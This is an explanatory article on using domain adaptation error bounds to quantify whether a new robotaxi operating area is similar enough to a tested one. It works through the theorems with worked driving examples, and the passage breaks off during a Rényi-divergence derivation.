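# Domain adaptation bounds as a formal basis for claims that two operating areas are similar

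## What it means to claim that two operating areas are similar

Domain adaptation theory is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictors trained or tested on data from one setting, the source domain, that someone now wants to use in another, the target domain. Its central results are upper bounds on the error in the target domain, given the error in the source domain and some account of how the two domains differ. Developers of automated vehicles face the same problem in practice. A company that has driven millions of miles in one city would like that record to count in the next, and companies often argue that it should because the two cities are similar.

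Developers have good reason to want to show that a new operating area is similar to one they have already tested. Serious crashes are rare, so evidence about them is slow and expensive to collect. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the exposure needed to demonstrate a difference in safety at hundreds of millions of miles, and no developer can drive that far in every city before opening there. Lin, Guo and colleagues also hold that a safety conclusion covers only the domain in which someone measured it, and that anyone who extends it further must provide additional evidence. An argument from similarity is an attempt to provide that evidence without driving all the miles again.

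### Operating areas, scenarios and failure rates

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer intends its automated system to operate, including the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, defines its California ODD broadly. In Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission on 28 January, the ODD includes every type of road that a ride-hailing or delivery service can reach, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. The only other firm limit is the geographic boundary.

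An ODD lists the conditions that may occur but not how often they occur. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions that a deployed system will actually meet, including how often each occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, therefore represent a TOD as a probability distribution. Software engineers have long had a similar notion, the operational profile, which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) defines as the distribution of demands and operating conditions in use. Two cities can match on every line of an ODD and still have quite different TODs, for example because one has three times as many wet nights. Even within one area, a single ODD entry can cover different conditions, as "freeways" covers both open road and construction zones. Waymo's ODD included freeways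 when California ordered the company off them in November 2026. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the problem was encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

The unit of counting is the scenario, a short stretch of driving that ends in success or failure, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic or a pass around a double-parked van. The failure rate of a system in an area is the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn at random from that area. The conditional failure rate is the probability that it fails given a particular scenario description. A simple sum connects them:

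R = Σ p(x) · r(x)

Here R is the failure rate, p(x) is the share of the area's scenarios that fit description x, and r(x) is the conditional failure rate for that description. The sum runs over all descriptions.

A vehicle's failure rate can change with the shares of different scenarios, even if the vehicle and the roads stay the same. In a numerical example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suppose that adverse scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving in a city and 14 percent of winter driving. If, for illustration, a vehicle fails once in 10,000 adverse scenarios and once in a million others, its failure rate rises by half, from about 9.9 per million scenarios in summer to 14.9 per million in winter.

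Developers bring their evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that the claims in a safety case hold only for the ODD specified in those claims. If a developer wants evidence gathered in the source area to support a conclusion about the target area, the safety case needs a similarity claim to connect the two.

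### Waymo's version of the claim

Waymo is a good example because it expands quickly and has written down some of its reasoning. In September 2026 it opened rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its January filing, which covered San Diego among other places, said that Waymo had found its technology, through experience, to be "highly transferable to new environments". In the same sentence, Waymo promised to complete "a thorough validation process" before starting driverless operation in any new area, and to monitor performance continuously. The passenger safety plan in the filing adds that staff identify the applicable traffic law, study the "nuances" of driving in the new area and update the software before the vehicles drive there.

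Waymo gave slightly more detail in an earlier statement, *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which announced driverless operation in Miami and four other cities in November 2025. The company said it compares its driving performance in each new city "against a proven baseline" to validate the system and identify "unique local characteristics", which engineers then address as needed. It added that these local nuances were "becoming fewer with every city".

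These statements conflate transferability, which is a property of the driving system, with similarity, which is a property of a pair of areas. A robust system might do well in a city very unlike the last one, while a brittle system might fail in a very similar one. Waymo's wording is mostly about the system, though its search for local characteristics also concerns the areas. Waymo promises local validation each time, so it does not ask anyone to accept a new city on resemblance alone. But it does not state in either passage which performance measures it compares, how much local driving the comparison takes, or how large a shortfall would delay a launch. The system may well be "highly transferable", but an outsider cannot work out a failure rate for San Diego from that claim.

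The regulatory proceeding did not produce one either. California Public Utilities Commission staff approved the filing on 14 August 2026, but they reviewed only the passenger safety plan, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They left the vehicles' ability to drive safely to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had approved the larger ODD the previous November.

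### The older argument: proven in use

Safety engineers made arguments of this kind long before robotaxis. IEC 61508 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. Under it, a supplier may sometimes offer a component's service history in place of evidence that its makers followed the prescribed design methods. The standard's term for such a component is "proven in use".

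Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces an explanation by the standard's publisher that sets out the conditions. The earlier conditions of use must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" those of the new application. If they differ in any way, the supplier must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required safety level. The supplier also needs adequate failure records and a sufficient statistical basis for the failure rates it claims.

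None of this defines "sufficiently close", and related documents also use adjectives rather than a measure. According to Ladkin's *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013), the 2010 edition requires only "sufficiently similar" use for software. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". EEMUA, an industry body, uses the phrase "very similar applications" in *Prior use*, its account of a related concept. One can defend this looseness for a valve or a thermometer, which responds to only a few physical quantities, because an experienced assessor may be able to judge by eye whether two plants expose it to similar conditions. But that judgement can go wrong even for simple devices, and city traffic varies in far more ways.

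Ladkin imagines a supplier whose temperature sensor has logged over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, mostly in air at about 100°C. Occasionally a plant malfunctions and the air reaches 500°C. The operators then shut the plant down, and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer's plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. Both uses are within the sensor's specification, so an assessor accepts them as sufficiently similar. But the supplier has fitted new peripheral chips, which raise more error conditions in extreme heat, and without the restarts a log buffer overflows. The sensor fails about once every two weeks, while its safety level allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

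According to Ladkin, a statistician would have required an identical distribution of inputs, perfect detection of failures, and 300,000 hours of operation without a failure before relying on the sensor's history. A component that fails at a constant rate of once per 100,000 hours has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent, of surviving 300,000 hours, so a failure-free record of that length supports the required rate with 95 percent confidence. (Ladkin gives 90 percent, which is more cautious than the formula.) The sensor had enough hours, but the distribution of inputs was not identical, so the calculation applies to a plant other than the customer's.

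*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives the underlying reason with a simple model, in which software is a fixed rule that turns a sequence of inputs into an output. Some sequences lead to correct outputs, and a much smaller set leads to incorrect ones. The faults are in the software from the start, and the environment determines how often the software receives a sequence that leads to an incorrect output. A failure rate therefore describes the software and its environment jointly. For this reason, the paper requires that the environment behind a service history be representative of the new use, and that the records capture every failure and all time in service.

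We can't expect two cities to have identical distributions. If assessors can only judge two areas to be identical or, in their opinion, close enough, they end up either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it altogether, which is how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe current practice. A theory that quantified partial similarity would be an improvement.

### Three ways in which areas can differ

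Two areas may contain the same scenarios in different proportions. Every condition Ladkin's sensor met in the new plant had occurred at least briefly in some earlier plant, but the extremes came daily instead of rarely. The winter and summer figures above are a driving example. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Source evidence keeps much of its value here, because a developer who knows r(x) for each description and the new shares p(x) can recompute the sum.

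An area may also contain scenarios that the source area never produced. The standard example is Ariane 5, whose builders reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4. Ariane 4 flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003, and that subsystem caused none of its three failures. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder sideways. One variable exceeded the range that the Ariane 4 engineers had thought physically possible, both guidance computers crashed, and the maiden flight of June 1996 failed. Schäbe and Braband note that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument from the earlier record, however long. For road vehicles, Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's vehicles meeting new and unexpected situations as the company spreads to more cities.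 For such scenarios, the source record provides no value of r(x) to reuse. A developer who has never seen a scenario in the source area also cannot easily tell whether it is absent there or merely rare.

Finally, the same scenario may require different behaviour in each area. In most of California a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping. In New York City the same turn is illegal unless a sign permits it. A camera might record nearly the same scene in San Francisco and Manhattan, so counting scenarios would not reveal this difference. Waymo's promise to build local rules into its software directly addresses written law. Unwritten customs, such as how long a driver should wait for a hesitant pedestrian, are harder to list in advance.

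Two real cities will usually differ in all three ways. Someone who calls two cities similar may have checked only one, typically the mix of roads and weather, for which public statistics exist.

### Driving in the terms of the theory

Domain adaptation theory can represent each of these differences once driving is described in its terms. The table's example is a vehicle that has a record in San Francisco and is about to start driving in San Diego.

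| In the theory | In driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source domain | Source area, with its own mix of scenarios | San Francisco |
| Target domain | Target area, with its own mix | San Diego |
| Input | A scenario, as sensors or analysts describe it | A left turn at dusk with a car approaching |
| Right answer, or label | Right behaviour in that scenario | Yield, then turn |
| Predictor | The driving system | The software release under assessment |
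| Error | Failure; its average over an area is the failure rate | The turn forces the other car to brake hard |

The translation simplifies driving in two ways. Many theorems assume one right answer per input, whereas a good driver often has several acceptable options. Counting each scenario as a success or a failure also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death, unless the analyst defines failure narrowly. Both simplifications are tolerable in a first formal treatment, and the scenario-based failure rate of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues already includes the second.

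A formal similarity argument must use measured quantities to derive an upper limit on the new area's failure rate. The developer must be able to obtain these quantities from data, such as failures in the source area and scenario frequencies in both areas, without assuming the conclusion. A finding that two cities are 93 percent alike is not enough until someone shows how the other 7 percent can affect the failure rate. The limit must also be low enough to matter. If society tolerates one failure per million scenarios, a correct proof that the rate is below one in twenty is useless. Domain adaptation bounds at least have the required form, since they cap target error by the sum of source error, a distance between the areas, and a term for differences in correct behaviour.

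## How the basic bound is derived

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove the two standard bounds of this form in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Both concern a predictor with two possible outputs, such as "brake" and "do not brake". They define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function, which gives the right output for each input. The source and target domains have separate labelling functions, fₛ and fₜ, so the right output for the same input may differ between them.

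The source error of a predictor h, written εₛ(h), is the probability that h disagrees with fₛ on an input drawn at random from the source domain. The target error εₜ(h) is defined the same way for the target domain. The proofs also use εₛ(h, g), the probability that two arbitrary functions h and g disagree on a random source input, so εₛ(h) is short for εₛ(h, fₛ).

### Theorem 1: source error, distance and changed answers

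The first theorem holds for any predictor h:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + d₁ + min{ Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ|, Eₜ|fₛ − fₜ| }

Here d₁ is the L1 distance between the two input distributions. The last term is the average difference between the labelling functions, taken over source inputs (Eₛ) or target inputs (Eₜ), whichever average is smaller.

The proof uses an imaginary driving test. The predictor drives in the source area, but the examiner marks it by the target area's rules, so its error is εₛ(h, fₜ). Adding and subtracting this quantity gives an exact equation:

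εₜ(h) = εₛ(h) + [εₛ(h, fₜ) − εₛ(h, fₛ)] + [εₜ(h, fₜ) − εₛ(h, fₜ)]

Both terms in the first bracket use inputs from the source area, but they are scored against different rules. The scores can differ only where the rules differ, so the bracket is at most Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ|. If right turns at a red light make up 2 percent of source scenarios and the two areas' rules differ only there, changing the rules can add at most 0.02 to the error.

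In the second bracket the marking stays the same and the inputs change. If φₛ and φₜ are the probability densities of the two areas, the bracket equals

∫ (φₜ − φₛ) · |h − fₜ| dx

The factor |h − fₜ| is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 and the difference in densities with its absolute value cannot decrease the integral. The result is ∫|φₜ − φₛ| dx, which is d₁. This proves the bound with the source average. The proof for the target average follows the same steps, but uses the predictor's error in the target area measured against the source labeling function fₛ.

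Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. Ben-David and colleagues define the distance d₁ as twice the TV, so it runs from 0 to 2. Two areas with a TV of 0.10 therefore have a d₁ of 0.20. However, *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses "total variation distance" to mean the doubled quantity. Anyone applying a theorem from one paper to a distance from another should check that both use the same convention.

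The theorem also holds with TV in place of d₁, which is twice as large. Both densities integrate to 1, so the total amount by which φₜ exceeds φₛ equals the total amount by which it falls short. Each total is TV, and d₁ is their sum. Inputs that are rarer under φₜ than under φₛ can only reduce the second bracket, so the excess alone is enough to bound it. Feng and Tian (2024) prove this tighter form in *Lecture 2*, part of a short course on transfer learning, and give self-driving as an example of a setting where target data are hard to collect.

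### Theorem 2: differences that matter to a class of predictors

TV takes every event into account, including events that don't affect whether a predictor is right, so two cities could be far apart in TV just because their billboards are very different. Ben-David and colleagues call the L1 distance "overly strict" for this reason, and Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, note that it can be large even when adaptation should be easy. The L1 distance also can't be estimated accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

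The second theorem therefore considers fewer events. It starts from a hypothesis class H, the set of predictors under consideration, such as all those that one type of neural network can represent. Any two members of H disagree on some set of inputs (possibly an empty one). The HΔH-divergence compares the probabilities of these disagreement sets in the two areas:

d_HΔH = 2 · sup |Prₛ[h ≠ h′] − Prₜ[h ≠ h′]|

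The supremum, which can be read as a maximum, runs over all pairs h and h′ in H. The factor of 2 appears again, but it cancels because the theorem uses half the divergence. Since a disagreement set is only one kind of event, ½ d_HΔH cannot exceed TV.

As a toy example, let H contain only two rules, "slow down at night" and "slow down in rain". They disagree on dry nights and wet days. Suppose one city has far more freeway driving than another, but dry nights and wet days together make up the same share of scenarios in both. TV between the cities may be large, but the HΔH-divergence is zero. Mansour and colleagues extend the divergence to other ways of scoring errors and call the result "discrepancy distance". They point out that it can also be zero for two different distributions.

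The theorem also needs a substitute for the difference between labelling functions. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single member of H can reach. Let h* be the member that reaches it, so that λ = εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*). If no member of H does well in both areas, λ is large. Then, for every h in H,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

The proof relies on a triangle inequality for disagreement. With only two possible outputs, if two functions disagree on an input, any third function must disagree with at least one of them. The probability that the first two disagree is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of disagreeing with the third. The argument takes four steps:

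1. εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h*) + εₜ(h, h*). This is the triangle inequality in the target area, applied to h and fₜ, with h* as the third function.
2. εₜ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH. This step crosses from the target area to the source area. Both h and h* belong to H, so the definition of the divergence covers the set on which they disagree, and the probability of that set changes by at most ½ d_HΔH between the areas.
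3. εₛ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*). This is the triangle inequality in the source area, with fₛ as the third function.
4. Combining the three lines gives εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d_HΔH + εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem with a divergence estimated from samples, which adds a margin for sampling error. They explain that λ is necessary because they assume no particular relation between the two areas, so they can only limit the target error relative to a benchmark, which is h*.

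Step 2 was wrong in the first version of the theory. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) assumed one labelling function for both areas and used a divergence that compares the sets on which a single member of H outputs 1, instead of the sets on which two members disagree. The two rules above give a counterexample. Suppose the right behaviour in both areas is to slow down at night. The source area's scenarios are half dry days and half wet nights, and the target area's are half wet days and half dry nights.

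Night makes up half of the scenarios in both areas, and so does rain, so the 2006 divergence is zero. The night rule is always right, so λ is also zero. The rain rule makes no errors in the source area, so the 2006 theorem bounds its target error at zero, although the rule is wrong on every target scenario. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues) corrected the theorem a year later by introducing the HΔH-divergence. The two rules never disagree in the source area and always disagree in the target area, so ½ d_HΔH is 1, and the corrected bound on the rain rule's target error is also 1.

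Two operating areas can have the same shares of night driving and rain but differ greatly in how often it rains during night driving.

### A simpler bound for one finished vehicle

Theorem 2 suits a learner, meaning a program that picks a predictor from H after seeing source data. The bound holds for every member of H at once, so it holds for whichever one the learner picks. A developer who wants to take an existing software release to a new city has already picked the predictor, so the other members of H are irrelevant to the safety case.

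One might try to apply Theorem 2 to this situation by letting H contain only the finished vehicle. Mansour and colleagues examine the case of a single hypothesis and a single labelling function, and find that the right-hand side becomes 2εₛ(h) + εₜ(h) plus the divergence. A lone hypothesis has nothing to disagree with, so the divergence is zero. What remains is

εₜ(h) ≤ 2εₛ(h) + εₜ(h)

This is true of any two areas whatsoever, and useless, because the unknown target error appears on both sides.

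A larger H avoids the circularity but makes the bound depend on driving programs that nobody plans to deploy, and the benchmark h* may be a program that nobody has built. The bound is also loose when the areas do not differ at all. If the vehicle is already the best member of H, then λ is twice its failure rate, and the bound for an identical area is three times the true rate. Feng and Tian make the same comparison for a trained predictor. Without any shift, their version of the second bound is three times the best achievable error, while the version based on TV equals that error (ignoring, in both cases, the error added by learning from a finite sample).

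For one fixed system, a developer can work directly with the failure rates. With p again for the shares of scenarios and r for the conditional failure rates, these are Rₛ = Σ pₛ·rₛ and Rₜ = Σ pₜ·rₜ. Then

Rₜ = Rₛ + Σ (pₜ − pₛ)·rₛ + Σ pₜ·(rₜ − rₛ)

This is an exact equation, as one can check by multiplying out the sums. The sum containing pₜ − pₛ is the effect of the new mix of scenarios at the old conditional failure rates. Only scenarios that have become more frequent can make it positive, and no conditional failure rate exceeds 1, so this sum is at most TV. The sum containing rₜ − rₛ is the effect of changes in the conditional failure rates themselves. It is at most the average size of those changes, weighted by the target area's mix. The result is the bound for a fixed system:

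Rₜ ≤ Rₛ + TV + average change in conditional failure rate

As in Theorem 1, the average can use either area's mix, and the smaller one is valid.

The two added terms roughly match the distinction between covariate shift and concept shift in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018). In concept shift, unlike covariate shift, the right answer for the same input changes. The match is only rough because the conditional failure rate also depends on whatever the scenario description leaves out. For example, if the description "unprotected left turn" omits the road's slope and the new city is hillier, the vehicle may fail more often on such turns, even though the right behaviour is the same.

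This version is easier to apply to a finished vehicle because it does not require anyone to choose H or find the best joint error. It also does not assume that every scenario has a single right answer, because an assessor only has to record whether the scenario ended in failure. It can also be tighter than Theorem 1. For example, San Francisco and Manhattan have different rules about turning right at a red light, so Theorem 1 adds a penalty for the difference. But a vehicle that never makes that turn waits in both places, and if waiting does not count as a failure, its conditional failure rate need not change.

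Returning to TV also has the drawback that irrelevant differences count again. Mansour and colleagues show how little of the difference between two areas can matter. For one fixed predictor and one labelling function, the change in error exactly equals the change in the probability of a single event, that the predictor is wrong on the input. TV takes the worst case over all events because the developer does not know which inputs the predictor gets wrong. A developer who knew this, and knew how common those inputs were in the new area, would not need a bound.

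The fixed-system bound also does not correct for selective use of evidence. Suppose a developer tests twenty releases on the same recorded source scenarios and keeps the one with the fewest failures. That release probably did well partly by luck, so its measured failure rate is likely to be too low. Bounds for learners include a margin for this kind of selection, and the margin grows with the complexity of H. With the fixed-system bound, the developer has to estimate Rₛ from driving that played no part in choosing the release.

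### A worked example with four scenario types

This example uses invented figures to show how the terms behave. All driving falls into four types of scenario, and for each type, the vehicle's conditional failure rate is the same in both areas. The last two columns give that rate multiplied by the type's share of driving in each area.

| Scenario type | Share in source | Share in target | Conditional failure rate | Failures per million source scenarios | Failures per million target scenarios |
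|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain following | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Night pedestrian crossing | 0.0999 | 0.19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Flooded road | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 2.9 | 102.7 |

The failure rate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the source area and 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ in the target area, roughly 35 times as high. Flooded roads cause nearly all of the increase. The vehicle handles them badly in both areas, but they occur in one scenario in 10,000 in the source area and one in 100 in the target area.

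TV is the sum of the increases in share. The share of night crossings rises by 0.0901 and that of flooded roads by 0.0099, so TV is 0.10. The share of plain following falls by the same total, and d₁ includes both the increases and the decrease, so it is 0.20. The conditional failure rates do not change, so the last term of the bound is zero. The bound on the target failure rate is therefore 0.0000029 + 0.10, or about 0.10.

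The bound is 0.1000029, or about one failure in every ten scenarios, which is more than 900 times the true rate. Reducing the source failure rate to zero would lower the bound only to 0.1. The rest of the bound is TV, which measures how much the mix of scenarios has changed and gives no extra weight to those in which the vehicle is likely to fail. Flooded roads cause almost all the harm but contribute only about a tenth of TV. Night crossings contribute the rest, although they add less than one failure per million scenarios.

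No smaller upper limit on the target failure rate can be derived from the source failure rate and TV alone. Given only those two numbers, a tenth of the target area's scenarios might be of a kind that never occurs in the source area, and the vehicle might fail in every one of them. The table shows that all four scenario types occur in both areas, which rules this out, but the bound does not use that information.

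An upper bound of 0.10 means only that the failure rate is no higher than 0.10. It is not an estimate of that rate, and a large bound is not evidence that the new area is dangerous. If the two areas are swapped, the developer has driven in the flood-prone city and wants to expand to the drier one. TV is the same in both directions and the source failure rate is now 0.0001027, so the bound is again about 0.10. Yet this move cuts the failure rate per scenario by a factor of 35. A regulator who sees only the bound therefore cannot tell whether the developer is about to enter the much more dangerous city or the much safer one.

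## Which distance to use when failures are rare

A bound that adds 0.10 to the source failure rate cannot support a claim of at most one failure per million scenarios. The source failure rate and the TV distance together must come to no more than one in a million, so TV alone can be no larger than that. Even within a single city, the mix of scenarios changes far more over a year. In the earlier example of summer and winter driving, adverse scenarios rise from 9 to 14 percent of the total, which gives a TV of 0.05. The winter failure rate is 14.9 per million scenarios, but the TV bound shows only that it is at most about 50,000 per million.

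Most published bounds have this additive form. The survey by Redko and colleagues classifies 21 groups of bounds by how they combine the source error with the divergence, and 18 of them add the two. Newer work often does the same. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) adds a multiple of a distance to a weighted average of source errors. Replacing TV with a distance that ignores harmless differences can make the sum smaller, but the distance still has to be about as small as the failure rate the developer wants to claim. The other three groups multiply the source error by a measure of how the areas differ, and multiplying instead of adding matters more than the choice of distance.

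### Discrepancy distance

The discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues starts from a score L for how much two members of H disagree. It is the largest change in their average disagreement when the scenarios come from the target area instead of the source area:

disc = max |Lₜ(h, h′) − Lₛ(h, h′)|

If L records only whether the two outputs differ, this distance is half the HΔH-divergence. L can also measure how much they differ, which suits driving better because two programs disagree much more when one stops for a pedestrian and the other drives on than when one chooses 30 mph and the other 32.

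Mansour and colleagues also prove a bound with different remaining terms. Let hₛ* and hₜ* be the best members of H for the source and target areas. For any symmetric score that obeys the triangle inequality,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(hₜ*) + εₛ(h, hₛ*) + disc + εₛ(hₛ*, hₜ*)

If the areas are identical and the vehicle is already the best member of H, this bound equals the true failure rate, while the bound with λ is three times as large. However, the first term of the bound without λ is the target-area failure rate of a program that may not exist, and source data cannot supply that rate.

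The size of the distance depends on H. In the four-scenario example, if H contains every possible way of handling the four types, the discrepancy distance with right-or-wrong scoring equals TV, 0.10. If the members of H differ only in how they handle flooded roads, the distance is 0.0099, the increase in the share of flooded roads. That is still 96 times the true target failure rate. If all members handle flooded roads in the same way, flooded roads do not contribute to the distance, even though they cause nearly all the failures. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026), which starts from the HΔH bound, also warns that a classifier can fail in the target domain despite a low divergence.

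### f-divergences

The density ratio of a scenario, w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), is how many times more likely the scenario is in the target area than in the source area. An f-divergence applies a convex function φ, with φ(1) = 0, to this ratio and averages the result over the source area:

D_φ = Σ pₛ · φ(w)

The function ½|w − 1| gives TV, w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and (w − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. These three measures give different weights to the same differences. In the four-scenario example, the share of flooded roads increases a hundredfold. This increase accounts for only 5 percent of TV, whose formula counts decreases in share as well as increases, but for 91 percent of χ², because χ² squares the relative change.

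Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, bound the target error by the sum of the source error, λ and a version of the f-divergence based only on disagreements between h and other members of H. They invert the ratio, putting the source in the numerator. They also state that their version never exceeds the ordinary f-divergence, which would let a developer substitute a known quantity such as KL.

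Wang and Mao (2024) point out in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* that this statement is wrong. The 2021 definition takes an absolute value, which the proof ignores. The KL divergence between an area and itself is zero, but for two programs that never disagree, the 2021 formula for KL gives |0 − e⁻¹|, so the supposedly smaller quantity is at least about 0.37. The main bound of Acuna and colleagues still holds, but a developer cannot replace its distance with KL. Wang and Mao also found in experiments that the version with the absolute value can explode during training.

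Their own bound drops the absolute value:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + √(2D) + λ

Here D is a restricted KL divergence that is no larger than the ordinary one. The square root makes this bound hard to use for rare failures, since D would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³ to keep this term below one in a million. Wang and Mao therefore prove a second bound that compares h only with predictors that have low source error. In the extreme case where these predictors never disagree with h in the source area, their disagreement with h in the target area is at most about 0.79 · D. This is a large improvement, but D still has to be about one in a million to keep that disagreement below one in a million.

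In the four-scenario example, the KL divergence from target to source is 0.076. Substituting it for D gives a square-root term of 0.39. For a fixed system, Pinsker's inequality applies directly and bounds TV by √(KL/2), which halves the term to 0.19. The term without the square root is 0.06. All three values are hundreds or thousands of times the true failure rate.

### Wasserstein distance and smooth failure rates

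TV treats a change from light rain to slightly heavier rain the same as a change from light rain to a flood. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the scenarios are, using a measure of distance between individual scenarios, such as the difference in water depth. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the source mix into the target mix.

A bound based on this distance needs a smoothness condition. A function is K-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove that if every member of H is K-Lipschitz,

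εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + 2K·W + λ

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The factor of 2 appears because the disagreement between two such functions can change twice as fast as either function. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, had already proved a Wasserstein bound under a different condition, which restricts H to a space of functions defined by a kernel. For one fixed predictor with a smooth loss, *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives a simpler result, without λ or the factor of 2. In driving terms, if the conditional failure rates are the same in both areas and K-Lipschitz, then

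Rₜ ≤ Rₛ + K·W

This bound is additive too, but a small K can make the added term small. If the distance between any two different scenario types is 1, W equals TV, and K is the difference between the highest and lowest conditional failure rates. In the four-scenario example, K is about 0.01, so the bound is 0.0000029 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.001. This is about a hundredth of the TV bound, which is higher because it also covers a vehicle that fails every time it meets some type of scenario.

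A developer who wants this improvement must show that no type of scenario has a conditional failure rate above 1 in 100. For a single type, about 300 encounters without a failure would support that limit with 95 percent confidence. If the type is as rare as flooded roads in the source area, collecting 300 encounters takes about 3 million scenarios.

A more informative measure of distance could make the bound tighter still. If the distance between two scenarios were the difference in their conditional failure rates, K would be 1 and the bound in this example would be exact. But a developer would need to know all the failure rates to compute this distance.

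Shen and colleagues defend their smoothness condition by noting that neural networks consist of Lipschitz parts, and that regularisation keeps the weights from growing too large. This shows that K exists, but not that it is small enough for a safety claim. A network's constant can be as large as the product of its layers' constants, so twenty layers that can each double a difference allow a K of about a million. A decision to brake jumps from no to yes at some threshold, and a function with a jump is not Lipschitz for any K. The vehicle's failure rate may be smoother than its decisions, because it averages over details that the description leaves out, but the developer would have to show that separately.

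### Why the TV bound cannot be improved

Without extra information such as a limit on K, no formula can improve on the TV bound for a fixed system whose conditional failure rates are the same in both areas. To prove this, let ε be the source failure rate and δ the TV, with ε + δ at most 1. Suppose there are only two types of scenario, A and B, and the vehicle always fails in A and never fails in B. Type A makes up a share ε of scenarios in the source area and ε + δ in the target area.

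The total variation distance between these areas is δ, the source failure rate is ε, and the target failure rate is ε + δ, the highest rate the bound allows. Any formula that gave a smaller upper limit from ε and δ alone would therefore be false for this vehicle.

A similar worst case exists for any two real areas. The vehicle always fails in scenario types that are more common in the target area than in the source area, and never fails in others. In the four-scenario example, it fails at every night crossing and on every flooded road. These two types together make up 0.10 of scenarios in the source area and 0.20 in the target area, so the failure rate rises by 0.10, which is the full TV distance.

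The developer's data rule out that vehicle, because it would have failed in 10 percent of source scenarios and the real one failed in 2.9 per million. The TV bound does not take this into account. A better bound would use the fact that frequent failures in scenarios common in the source area appear in the source record.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Suppose again that the conditional failure rates are the same in both areas, and that every scenario in the target area also occurs in the source area. The target failure rate is then a weighted version of the source failure rate, with the density ratios as weights:

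Rₜ = Σ pₜ · r = Σ pₛ · w · r

Hölder's inequality separates the weights from the failures. For any number α greater than 1,

Σ pₛ · w · r ≤ (Σ pₛ · w^α)^(1/α) × (Σ pₛ · r^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α)

The second factor contains r^(α/(α−1)). Since r lies between 0 and 1 and the exponent is greater than 1, replacing this term with r cannot decrease the sum. The second factor is therefore at most Rₛ^((α−1)/α).

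The first factor depends only on the two areas. The Rényi divergence of order α expresses it as

D_α = (1/(α−1)) · ln Σ pₜ^α / pₛ^(α−1)

The sum inside the logarithm is the same as Σ pₛ · w^α, so the first factor is exp(((α−1)/α) · D_α). Putting the two together gives

Rₜ ≤ Rₛ^((α−1)/α) × exp(((α−1)/α) · D_α)

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove this as a lemma for any bounded loss. As α grows, the exponent of Rₛ approaches 1 and the other factor approaches the largest density ratio, w_max. In the limit,

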